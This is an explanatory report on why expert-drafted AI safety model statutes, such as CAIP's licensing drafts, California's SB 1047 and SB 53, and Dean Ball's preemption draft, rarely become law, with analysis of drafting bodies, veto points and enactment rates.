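# Why expert-drafted model statutes for AI safety go unadopted

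## Model statutes and the steps from draft to law

A model statute is a complete draft law that a body without legislative power writes for legislatures to enact if they choose. In the United States the practice goes back to the 1890s, when lawyers began drafting uniform commercial laws for the states. Researchers and campaigners now write model statutes for AI safety, the prevention of catastrophic harm from the most capable AI systems. By July 2026 California, New York and Illinois had passed AI safety laws, but these were less demanding than the strictest drafts, which no legislature had enacted.

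American lawyers distinguish a uniform act from a model act, though both are model statutes in the wider sense. The drafters of a uniform act want every state to pass it word for word, because the benefit comes from having the same law on both sides of a state line. With a model act, a state can take only part of it or change the wording, and the drafters still get most of what they wanted. The Uniform Law Commission (ULC), a body of state-appointed lawyers that has drafted laws for the states since 1892, uses both labels. Under its *New Project Criteria*, the ULC labels a draft uniform if it expects a large number of states to enact it and uniformity is a main aim. That expectation can be wrong, as it was for a uniform act on marital property that only Wisconsin passed and the ULC later relabelled a model act (Gary and Rosenberg, 2021, *Wisconsin's Role in the Uniform Law Commission*).

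Neither label is binding. Even if all fifty states passed identical versions of a uniform act, they would have no contract with each other, as a lawyer for the Council of State Governments explains in APHSA's *Comparison*. Any state could amend its version the next year without answering to the others. States that want to bind each other have to sign an interstate compact, which courts enforce as a contract.

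### Who writes them

The Uniform Law Commission (ULC) has produced more than 300 uniform and model acts. It says that its commissioners are lawyers who serve without pay, that governors appoint them in most states, and that most of its money comes from state budgets. Its founders wanted the states to harmonise their laws themselves because they feared that Congress would otherwise pass a federal law.

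The American Law Institute (ALI), a private society of judges, practising lawyers and law professors, wrote the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) with the ULC. Its AI project, *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, which its council approved in October 2024, aims instead to produce principles for deciding who pays when an AI system causes harm. The participants include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The principles build on existing court-made law and are written for courts and regulators, so a judge could rely on them without a vote by any legislature.

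State insurance regulators draft model laws through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), and state legislators do so through the National Council of Insurance Legislators, as IRMI's *What is an insurance model law* describes. The NAIC used to approve a model law by simple majority. PropertyCasualty360's *NAIC considers what a vote really means* (2008) reported that it raised the threshold to two-thirds after members found that legislatures often did not pass the models, hoping that broader support at the start would help later. ThinkAdvisor's *NAIC changes model law policy* (2007) adds that two committees must now agree before drafting begins. The subject must also call for a national standard, and the association must commit staff and money to promoting the result. A proposal that does not meet these requirements can become a guideline, which NAIC's *Model Laws* describes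 as a regulatory best practice. A year after the change, the commissioners still disagreed about what a vote for a model law meant.

Advocacy groups and think tanks don't have to follow a set procedure. They write a text, find a legislator to introduce it and campaign for it. Three such groups, Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, sponsored SB 53, the AI safety bill that California passed in 2025, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 53* (2025). In California, a bill's "sponsor" is the outside organisation behind it, and its "author" is the legislator who carries it. This route is much faster than the ULC's, but an advocacy group doesn't have officially appointed lawyers in every state with a duty to promote the text.

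### How the ULC chooses and approves a draft

Anyone may propose a subject to the ULC. A screening committee passes the better proposals to the executive committee, which can set up a study committee. Before any drafting begins, the study committee reports, normally within a year, on what problem a draft would solve, what the states have already done and whether they would be likely to enact the draft. The ULC suggests in its criteria starting 12 to 15 studies a year and sending the best five or six on to drafting, so most studies should not lead to a draft.

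A drafting committee then takes over. According to the Uniform Law Commission's *Drafting Committees*, it consists of commissioners from various states and a "reporter", usually a law professor, who does the main drafting. The American Bar Association sends an adviser, interest groups may send observers, and the meetings are open to the public. The committee works for at least two years and normally brings its text to two annual meetings, where all the commissioners debate it line by line. Finally, each state delegation casts one vote, and approval requires a majority of the delegations present and at least 20 votes. The commissioners must then try to get a uniform act before their own legislatures, unless they think it unsuitable for their state.

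Dahlberg and Morris estimate in *The Uniform Law Process Takes its Time* that the whole process takes four years or more. A draft begun when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 would have reached the states no earlier than the end of 2026.

Speed is probably the smaller problem, because the ULC has long steered away from subjects like AI safety. *The ULC Project Selection Process* (Hecht 2020) reproduces the older policy, which told the commission to avoid, as a general rule, subjects that were "entirely novel" or that were controversial because the states differed in their social, economic or political outlook. The commission also had to ask whether well-organised and well-funded groups would oppose a draft, and whether Congress was likely to act. Frontier AI safety does badly on all these points. Under the current criteria, a chance to shape an emerging area of law counts in a proposal's favour,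 and doubts about uniformity need not prevent a study, but political controversy and likely opposition still weigh against drafting.

In spring 2026 the Uniform Law Commission's *Study Committees* included a committee on the use of AI by state governments. According to CDIA, a trade association, it dates from September 2023 and deals with matters such as procurement, audits and bias. No study or drafting committee was working on the safety of frontier models. Some states screen acts again after the commission approves them. Gary, a Wisconsin commissioner, and Rosenberg write that Wisconsin's delegation by tradition does not promote approved acts that seem politically controversial.

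### From draft to enforceable law

Once a draft is ready, somebody has to turn it into a bill. In Wisconsin, the delegation first sends a uniform act to the state bar for comment. Legislative lawyers then fit it to the state's existing statutes, and a legislator introduces it. Members can then amend it like any other bill. Gary and Rosenberg note that the changes are sometimes so extensive that the result no longer counts as an enactment of the uniform act.

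A bill goes to a committee, whose chair can often stop it by never scheduling a vote, and then to the floor of the first chamber. The second chamber repeats the process, except in Nebraska, which has only one. If the bill passes, the governor signs or vetoes it, and overriding a veto takes a supermajority in most states. Each stage at which one person or body can stop the bill is called a veto point.

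SB 53 went through these steps in under nine months. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in January 2025, a year after introducing SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had since vetoed. The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 to 0, and the Assembly's privacy committee approved it by 10 to 0. Amendments on 5 September sent it back to the same committee for a hearing on 11 September, and Newsom signed it on 29 September. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks from their models, and to report serious incidents to the state.

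Most of SB 53's duties apply to a "frontier model", which the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Lawmakers chose a threshold that developers can check in advance, but it becomes outdated. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less compute than that, including some that advanced the state of the art. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, so it is comparable with the legal definition. Taken literally, the definition exempts those models from the duty to publish a report on each new frontier model, although a company that has trained even one model above the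 threshold remains a frontier developer. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them, by passing another bill through the same veto points.

A court can still strike down a signed law. One common ground is preemption, the displacement of state or local law by the law of a higher government. A federal law preempts stricter state laws if it sets a ceiling, but not if it sets only a floor. SB 53 overrides recent city and county rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers, and it gives way wherever federal law preempts it. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk* (2026). *Zooming In On AI* (Orzechowski, Touma and colleagues, 2026) points out that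 the order does not itself displace any state law. An act of Congress could, and in June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

Once enacted, a law still needs someone to enforce it. Under SB 53, only California's Attorney General can seek civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. Employees can sue over retaliation for whistleblowing, but people injured by a frontier model get no new right to sue. California included such a right, called a private right of action, with fixed damages in SB 243, its law on companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *The Big Long List Of U.S. AI Laws*. The difference matters to companies because an Attorney General has a limited staff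 and many other priorities, while private lawyers can bring as many cases as look profitable.

In parliamentary systems, the main obstacle is getting the government to introduce a draft. In Britain, ministers control most of the time in the House of Commons, and a government with a majority rarely loses a vote on its own bill. A draft is therefore likely to pass if ministers adopt it, but it has almost no other route into Parliament. Even a parliamentary committee can only recommend legislation. When the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for immediate action in September 2026, the government had two months to respond and no obligation to introduce a bill.

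### An illustration: five veto points at 70%

Suppose that a draft has found a legislator to introduce it in every state, and that it then faces five veto points: a committee, two chambers, the governor and a court challenge. Give it a 70% chance at each, assuming that it survived the ones before. These are invented numbers for illustration, and fairly generous ones. The chance of getting through all five is

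0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17,

or about 17%. If the fifty states decided independently, roughly 8 of them would end up with the law. A draft can be the favourite at every single stage and still fail in more than forty states. To win half of them it would need odds of about 87% at each stage.

The states do not decide independently. National trade associations lobby in many capitals at once; two of them, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed SB 53 unless its author amended it. Legislators copy bills that have passed elsewhere. One act of Congress could remove every state's law on the same day. These links leave the average at 8 but make it far more likely that very few or very many states pass the draft. If the states decided independently, the chance that none of the fifty would pass it would be about 1 in 10,000. Yet Gary and Rosenberg report that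 no state enacted the Uniform Statute of Limitations Act of 1937, or the revised UCC articles that the ULC withdrew in 2011 after eight years and industry opposition. The odds for those drafts may have been far below 70%, but odds that poor in every state at once suggest a shared cause.

The stages within a state also affect each other. A committee chair who expects a veto may not hold a hearing. An author who expects one may narrow the bill first, which makes it more likely to pass but less valuable if it does.

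### No adoption, diluted adoption, full adoption

The number of laws passed is therefore a poor measure of a draft's success, and it helps to distinguish three outcomes.

"No adoption" covers a draft that nobody introduces, a bill that dies in committee, and a bill that a governor vetoes, as happened to SB 1047. "Full adoption" means that a legislature passes the draft with its duties and remedies intact, apart from technical changes to fit the state's own code. The Uniform Negotiable Instruments Law of 1896, which covered cheques and similar documents, was the first uniform act that every state adopted.

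Diluted adoption occurs when a legislature passes a law that keeps a draft's subject and structure but drops its strongest duties or remedies. SB 53 fits this description when compared with the version the Assembly committee first approved. That version required third-party audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, and it allowed penalties of up to $10 million. The signed law dropped the audits and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million, but kept the duty to publish a framework.

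Whether a state has diluted a model statute is partly a matter of judgement, and official tallies tend to be lenient. ULC staff count a state law as an enactment if it is "substantially similar" to the uniform text. Every state eventually adopted all or part of the UCC, but its original drafters were troubled by how much the states had changed it.

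## Model statutes written for AI safety

Very few people have written a complete statute on catastrophic risk from AI. Most proposals are outlines of a page or two that leave definitions and enforcement for later. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, for example, published a one-page framework in September 2023 and had not turned it into a bill by May 2025, according to Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small Washington advocacy group. CAIP published a full draft law in April 2024 and a rewritten version a year later, but Congress never took up either.

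### The 2024 draft: a licensing agency

CAIP's first version, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, would have created a federal agency to license the most capable AI systems. The President would choose its head, subject to Senate confirmation. The agency's senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a leading AI developer in the past three years. In *RTFB*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz went through the text section by section soon after it came out.

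The draft had four tiers. Systems trained with fewer than 10^24 computing operations started in the lowest, and their developers had no duties. A system above that threshold was "medium-concern", and its developer had to register the training plan in advance, test the system every month and stop training if it scored 80% on any of several benchmarks. A system became "high-concern" if it had a capability that could pose a major security risk, or if it was at or near the frontier of AI development. The agency would have a year to define the top tier, "extremely high-concern", and 30 months to write rules for deploying systems in it. It would have to consider, among other things, whether the developer had a mathematical proof that the system was aligned. Mowshowitz thought that no system in this tier could currently qualify for deployment, and he approved of that.

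A high-concern system would need separate permits for the hardware, for training, for holding the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and for deployment. Each permit would cover one cluster, system, set of weights or group of users, so a substantial change would require a new application. Three officials chosen at random, called "AI Judges", would decide within 60 days with help from technical evaluators. A developer who lost could appeal to a board and then to the courts. Makers of tools for specialised tasks, such as weather forecasting or fraud detection, could use a form of less than two pages.

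The officials would score each application. To get a training permit, a developer would have to predict the system's capabilities and plan for the prediction being wrong. To get a deployment permit, it would need evidence that the system was robustly aligned and a plan to monitor it and, if necessary, shut it down. A developer that publishes its weights can hardly promise a shutdown, because it has no control over copies that other people download. The draft let officials weigh the benefits of open release, but Mowshowitz concluded that an honest reading of the criteria would rule it out for high-concern models.

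Developers would also have faced strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even without proof of negligence, with an exception for honest errors. Injured people could sue, and courts could add punitive damages. Training a system after the agency refused a permit would have been a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison. The President could declare an AI emergency lasting up to a year, and the government could then suspend permits, seize model weights or impose a general moratorium.

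Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the scheme an unconstitutional prior restraint because developers would need official permission to release anything. Matt Mittelsteadt attacked a clause that asked courts to amend any unconstitutional part of the act if striking it down would leave the act ineffective. Mowshowitz defended that clause and most of the act's structure. His own objection, which is harder to answer, was that officials could consider an applicant's reputation and the act set no pass mark. A developer might therefore spend a fortune on a system without knowing whether officials would allow its release, and an administration could favour the companies it liked.

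### The 2025 draft: audits before permits

CAIP rewrote the act in April 2025 to make it more acceptable to Republicans. Green-Lowe said the new version relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy and administrative law. According to the Center for AI Policy (2025), the Responsible AI Act of 2025 covered only the largest general-purpose systems and exempted any developer that spent less than $1 billion on training.

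Before deploying such a system, a developer would need independent auditors to certify that its safeguards were adequate against catastrophe. A new federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, would review the audit, ask for further safeguards if needed, and issue or refuse a deployment permit. Green-Lowe argued that compulsory audits would give evaluators more bargaining power. Some developers already hire outside evaluators, but because no law requires it, they can give the evaluators an unfinished model and too little time. Developers would find it much harder to ignore an evaluator whose doubts could block a release.

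The hardware rules were fairly modest. The largest data centres would have to meet minimum standards of physical and computer security and check who their customers were. Wholesalers would have to report if they sold at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter. CAIP wanted the government to be able to impose a pause in AI development, though it did not advocate one. Green-Lowe pointed out that the government did not even have a list of the country's data centres. A separate team of federal analysts would track trends in chips and models.

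The 2025 act set a standard of care and made developers, plug-in makers and users jointly liable for a catastrophe they had all helped cause, so that a developer could not shift liability to a partner with no money. The federal government could sue on the public's behalf. Private groups could sue under the act only if they had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damages; below that, they had only the claims other laws gave them. The act kept the emergency powers, with compensation for innocent parties.

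These were large concessions to make before any legislator had negotiated over the text. But CAIP kept the permit, which was probably the hardest part to win support for.

### Who may change the definitions

The 2025 act would have let the new office revise its technical thresholds by regulation, including the definitions of a high-compute developer, a high-performance AI chip and a major hardware cluster. One reason given in the text was improvement in algorithmic efficiency.

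A reader of Green-Lowe's post complained that the act was too prescriptive. The reader argued that a threshold such as 10^26 operations would at first catch models that nobody meant to regulate and later, as training became more efficient, might miss the most capable ones. Green-Lowe replied by quoting the act's clause on revising definitions. The reader also worried more broadly that audits and permits might turn out to be the wrong tools.

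Green-Lowe had the stronger argument on thresholds. The reader was right that fixed numbers go out of date, as Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's models showed, but CAIP's clause would have let an office lower the threshold on its own. California's officials cannot do that under SB 53. The wider worry is fair, but it applies to any law that requires something specific.

The European Commission already has a similar power under Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act, which lets it amend the thresholds without new legislation, as the Center for Data Innovation notes. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would give US officials only part of that power. It also defines a frontier model by 10^26 operations, according to Representative Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that officials could raise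 the coverage thresholds but not lower them. They could exempt more models as computing gets cheaper, but they could not cover a dangerous model trained with less computing than the threshold.

### No sponsor, then no organisation

CAIP released its 2024 draft without a congressional sponsor, after about 80 meetings on Capitol Hill. Some people who wanted AI regulation thought this was a mistake, because a bill with no visible support could make the cause look weak. By May 2025 CAIP had held 406 meetings. Green-Lowe's account of its achievements up to then includes edits that three congressional offices accepted to their own bills and about a dozen public endorsements, but no member of Congress willing to introduce the act.

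In its *Model Legislation* (2025), the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) offered to help offices write a compromise or split off a single topic from the act, and did not mind whether its name appeared. It also described the act as roughly the minimum needed for humanity to have a reasonable chance of survival.

Green-Lowe gave several reasons for the lack of progress in Congress. Offices mostly wanted to support bills that could pass, so they kept asking what other groups thought. Many staffers had never heard that AI could cause a catastrophe. Any binding duty on American developers was already at the edge of what Congress would discuss, and meetings tended to end quickly when CAIP's staff brought up a ban or a pause. He also blamed wars, leadership fights, the budget and the 2024 election for distracting Congress from AI bills in general.

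Distraction is a poor explanation for the missing sponsor, although it does explain why bills did not pass. Introducing a bill takes little time, and in every Congress members introduce thousands that they do not expect to pass. In December 2024, in the same distracted Congress, five senators from both parties introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* called it the first federal bill to provide robust oversight of frontier AI. It died when that Congress ended a few weeks later. Green-Lowe noted that it dealt only with the misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction, and not with AI systems that act against human wishes. Senators were evidently willing to sponsor a new safety office when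 the danger was familiar, which makes Green-Lowe's point about the limits of acceptable discussion more convincing than his point about the calendar.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) then ran out of money. It cost about $1.6 million a year to run and had two lobbyists for 535 members of Congress and some 250 committees and subcommittees. Its funding fell by more than half in 2025. Green-Lowe wrote that Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and several other funders had turned it down without specific criticisms, and that some no longer thought politics an effective way to promote AI safety. A former employee later partly blamed CAIP itself for hiring too quickly and lacking technical expertise. In their last normal week of work, the staff finished an estimate of what the act would cost, according to CAIP's newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77*. CAIP ceased most operations in June 2025 and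 laid off most of its staff, but kept a confidential review service for bills and a network of volunteers.

Lack of money cannot explain the outcome of the first 406 meetings, but it did undo Green-Lowe's longer-term plan. He did not expect Congress to act in any particular year. He wanted a finished text and a set of contacts ready when a disaster or a "warning shot" made Congress want a law, because he thought the AI safety movement had wasted such a moment in spring 2023 by having neither. The ULC's commissioners are still there to promote a draft years later, but CAIP's draft lost nearly all its promoters within 14 months of publication.

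A year later the federal government began to license AI models without a statute. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing it from the public. The Institute for Law & AI described the result as a de facto licensing regime. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote that the administration was regularly blocking releases on unspecified criteria. Critics had objected to the discretion in CAIP's 2024 draft, but it at least had published criteria, a 60-day limit and a right of appeal.

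### SB 1047: a bill with an author

California's SB 1047 got much further than CAIP's draft, partly because it had a legislator behind it from the start. Senator Wiener introduced it in February 2024. Its sponsors were Economic Security California Action, Encode Justice and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a research organisation that studies catastrophic risks from AI. SB 1047 was an expert draft in the sense that specialists helped to shape the text and campaigned for it, but Wiener decided what went into it, and nobody offered it to other states to copy.

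The version that the legislature passed in August 2024 applied to a "covered model", defined as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. Fine-tuned versions counted if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds by regulation, but not the cost thresholds.

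An earlier version of the bill also covered any model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations, however little computing it had used, as Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* explained in 2024. That test would have covered efficient models that a compute threshold misses, but it would have left developers less sure in advance whether the law applied to them. A cost floor of $100 million gave small companies reassurance that a capability test could not.

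Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, write a safety and security protocol, and be able to carry out a full shutdown. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy the developer controlled. It did not include copies other people had downloaded, which developers of open models could not have shut down. Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not release it.

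This was a much lighter arrangement than CAIP's. No official had to approve a model in advance. Developers made the judgement themselves, under a duty to take reasonable care, and from 2026 had to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. They also had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance and reports of safety incidents. An earlier text, the California Legislature's *CA SB1047*, required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury to a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. Amendments replaced the regulator with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would approve rules on thresholds and auditing but would not supervise companies day to day.

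The bill also required companies that run large computing clusters to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, assess whether the customer intended to train one, and be able to shut off the customer's computing power. These rules would have given the state a second source of information if a developer withheld information.

Only the Attorney General could enforce the developers' safety duties. Fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For most duties, a developer could be fined only if its violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, but a court could order a careless developer to change its conduct before then. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

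### Ball's draft and the Right to Compute Act

Some model statutes would limit regulation, with or without imposing new rules. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote a draft federal statute called the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*. Under the draft, AI developers would publish more about their models, and in exchange states would stop making certain rules for them for three years. Its opening findings favour ordinary negligence law over licensing.

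The draft would require companies to publish two kinds of document. Companies with at least 25 million monthly users in the United States would have to publish a "model spec" if children might foreseeably use their AI system. The spec would describe how the system should behave and which instructions take priority. Makers of language models designed for children would have to publish one regardless of company size. Companies that had spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 36 months would have to publish a safety framework that lists the capability thresholds at which they would stop training or deployment. Ball defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

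The safety framework must explain when and how the company will use independent evaluators, but the draft doesn't require it to use any. The draft also sets no minimum level of safety. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, would enforce the duty to publish. Courts hearing a claim about AI harm should consider who controlled the system and how the developer distributed it, but the draft creates no new right to sue.

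In return, states could not adopt or enforce laws that put new obligations on how developers build, test or release models in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health. They could still regulate the people and companies that use AI. The pause could still affect state safety laws even though catastrophic risk is not on the list, because "disclosure" includes requirements to disclose safety assessments, and the main duties in a law like SB 53 are duties to publish. A company could plausibly argue that the federal act suspended those duties. If the argument succeeded, the company would still have to publish a framework under federal law, but the state would lose its power to enforce.

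Congress has not passed Ball's draft, but the bargain behind it has persisted. The House draft of June 2026, described earlier, also contains a three-year bar on state laws. AI companies have written their own proposals, and Americans for Responsible Innovation counted federal blueprints from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI by August 2026. OpenAI's falls short of a model statute. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that it specified preemption far more fully than the measurements, thresholds and assessors that the rest depended on. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a testing regime similar to that of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they fly. Anthropic's proposal is closer to what CAIP had asked for.

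The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a non-profit that has drafted model laws for state legislators since 1973, wants to restrain the states directly. Its Right to Compute Act would require government agencies to show a compelling interest before restricting the lawful use of computing power, including cloud services and data centres, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026). In its toolkit of seven model policies, ALEC warns against broad licensing and against duties that rise with a system's risk, both central to CAIP's 2024 draft.

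At least one state, Montana, has enacted a law of this kind. It did so in April 2025, and added a requirement that anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure write a risk management policy. ALEC had an advantage over CAIP because many of its members are state legislators, who can sponsor its drafts, and because this draft puts no burden on AI companies. A right to compute law has a limited effect on safety law, however, since an ordinary statute cannot stop the same legislature from passing a stricter one later. It mainly restricts agencies and local governments, and gives companies an argument to use in court.

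### What the established drafting bodies have done

Neither the ULC nor the ALI has drafted anything on catastrophic risk from AI. The ULC's study of AI use by state governments has not led to a drafting committee. The committees it set up in February 2026 cover subjects on which fifty states might well agree. The two drafting committees are on deed fraud and pet custody after divorce, and the five study committees are on government ethics, cash payments, vehicle subscriptions, charitable gifts and payment fraud, according to the Uniform Law Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026).

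The American Law Institute's project on civil liability is closer to the subject but unfinished. Its advisers were due to discuss a draft on 26 June 2026, according to *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. Liability rules can make developers more careful, and they could apply to disasters as well as small accidents. But courts can award damages only after the harm has happened, and victims can collect only what the company is able to pay. This is a serious gap for the largest risks, which CAIP tried to address by combining liability with a permit. No organization with a standing duty to promote its drafts in the states has taken up that combination, or any other rule that applies before a model is released.

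### Drafts, duties and outcomes

| Draft | Written by | Strongest duty | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Advanced AI Act (2024) | CAIP | Federal permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment | No sponsor at launch; CAIP replaced it in 2025 |
| Responsible AI Act (2025) | CAIP | Independent audit and federal permit before deployment | Congress never took it up; CAIP ceased most operations in June 2025 |
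| SB 1047 (2024) | Scott Wiener, with three sponsoring groups | No release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains; yearly outside audits | California legislature passed it; governor vetoed it |
| AI Transparency and Innovation Act (2025) | Dean Ball | Publication of a safety framework, with a three-year pause on some state rules | Not enacted |
| Right to Compute Act | ALEC | Agencies must show a compelling interest before restricting computing | At least one state, Montana, has a law of this kind |
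| Principles on civil liability for AI | ALI | None before release; guidance to courts on who pays for harm | Still in draft in June 2026 |
| AI use by state governments | ULC | None yet | Under study; no draft |

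## How often expert drafts are enacted, and which ones

Most states do not enact most model statutes, and this was true long before anyone wrote one about AI. *Uniform Law and Its Impact on National Laws* (Maxeiner, 2009) cites a count that the law professor James White published in 1991. In almost a hundred years, the ULC had proposed about 200 uniform acts. Only about 10% of them had been adopted by 40 or more states, and more than half had been adopted by fewer than ten.

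### The ULC's record

White's two shares are enough to put limits on the average. Suppose that a tenth of the acts reached 40 to 50 states, half reached none to nine, and the rest reached 10 to 39. The average act then reached at least

0.1 × 40 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 8 states

and at most

0.1 × 50 + 0.5 × 9 + 0.4 × 39 ≈ 25 states.

A uniform act has therefore had between a one-in-six and a one-in-two chance of enactment in any given state. Wisconsin is near the top of that range, having enacted 147 of more than 300 uniform or model acts by 2021, according to the Wisconsin Policy Project (2021). These odds are for drafts that, unlike CAIP's, had already passed the ULC's screening for political controversy and had commissioners in every state to promote them.

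In *Strengthening Federalism*, Stein (2015) calls the ULC a great success by almost any measure and cites thousands of enactments. But 300 acts offered to 53 jurisdictions (the 50 states, Washington, D.C., Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands) make almost 16,000 possible enactments, so thousands could still be a fairly low rate. Stein's better argument is about the importance of the acts that pass. The UCC governs a large share of the country's commercial transactions, and one act like that may matter more than a hundred failures.

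Widely enacted drafts are mostly on subjects that few voters have opinions about. In its *Acts Overview*, the Uniform Law Commission lists the UCC and its acts on organ donation, trade secrets and child custody jurisdiction among its most widely adopted. The list also includes the Uniform Interstate Family Support Act, which Congress pushed states to adopt by making federal funding conditional on it. Maxeiner notes that the early commissioners did fairly well with commercial law and "flopped" with divorce law.

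The table shows how widely enactment varies. Its figures come from Stein, the Uniform Law Commission's *Current Acts*, and Smythe's *Why Was the Uniform Sales Act Adopted in Some States* (2008).

| Act | Approved | Uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Sales Act | 1906 | 34 of 48 states by 1947 |
| Uniform Business Corporation Act | 1928 | Three states, and part of it in a fourth; withdrawn in 1958 |
| Uniform Commercial Code | 1951 | 49 states by 1968 |
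| Uniform Probate Code | 1969 | All or part in at least 18 jurisdictions by 2015 |
| Revised Uniform Partnership Act | 1997 | About 40 jurisdictions by 2015 |
| Uniform Athlete Agents Act | 2000 | 42 states |

Any such count depends on when it is made. Pennsylvania enacted the UCC in 1953, but most other states waited to see what New York, the main commercial state, would do. Anyone judging the UCC in 1956 would have called it a failure. New York's law revision commission studied the code for years, the legislature passed it in 1962, and by 1968 nearly every state had it. Revised acts also start again with no enactments, as the ULC's athlete agents act did in 2015. The ULC itself doesn't seem satisfied with its results. Its then president, Anita Ramasastry, wrote in an *Annual Report* that she had asked a committee to work out how to improve the "legislative enactment process".

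### How AI bills compare

State legislatures enacted 131 of the 1,134 AI bills introduced in 2025, or 11.6%, according to a Computer & Communications Industry Association count reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The association wants Congress to override state AI laws, so it has a reason to count generously, but a narrower count gives a similar rate. FPF's *The State of State AI* (2025) tracked 210 bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI, of which legislatures had passed 20, or about 9.5%. The rate was probably higher in 2024, for which MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* recorded over 600 bills and nearly 100 laws.

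No comparable rate exists yet for 2026, but the number of laws has fallen only slightly. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counted 109 AI laws by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025 and 159 in all of 2025. The number of states passing them fell from 39 to 29. Companion chatbots were the most active topic, with more than 100 bills and 14 laws.

Bills on familiar harms seem to do better than bills about AI systems themselves. AEI's *More than 1000 AI bills later* found that Texas passed five of the 19 bills it introduced on child safety and biometrics, a category that includes deepfakes. New York introduced more bills on transparency and labelling than any other state but enacted few of them.

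Brennen reports that a handful of states introduced frontier safety bills in 2026 similar to the 2025 California and New York laws, and that only Illinois passed one. That passage rate is no worse than the average for AI bills, but few legislators introduced such a bill at all. All of the bills followed the thinner 2025 laws rather than the stricter drafts.

A bill and a uniform act are different units, however. A bill usually gets one session, whereas commissioners can bring back a uniform act every year. If an act had an 11.6% chance in each yearly session and the sessions were independent, its chance of passing within ten years would be

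1 − (1 − 0.116)^10 ≈ 0.71.

That figure is too high, because a legislature that rejected a draft last year usually still has the same objections this year. Even so, much of the Uniform Law Commission's advantage over other drafting bodies may be that it is still promoting its drafts ten years later.

### Where uniformity pays

States have tended to pass the ULC's drafts for which uniformity was worth having. In *An Economic Analysis of Uniform State Laws*, Ribstein and Kobayashi (1996) assessed whether the benefits of having one law everywhere would outweigh the costs for each of the ULC's proposals, and compared their assessments with what the legislatures had done.

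Under the test in *The non-uniformity of uniform laws* (Kobayashi and Ribstein, 2009), uniformity is useful when people can't easily tell which state's law will apply to what they are doing and can't settle the matter by contract. Accidents meet this test because victims don't negotiate with whoever injures them. Small, quick sales also meet it because arguing over the choice of law would cost more than the goods. Uniformity is much less useful for large or long-term contracts, because the parties can specify which state's law applies. States often rejected the ULC's drafts on those subjects.

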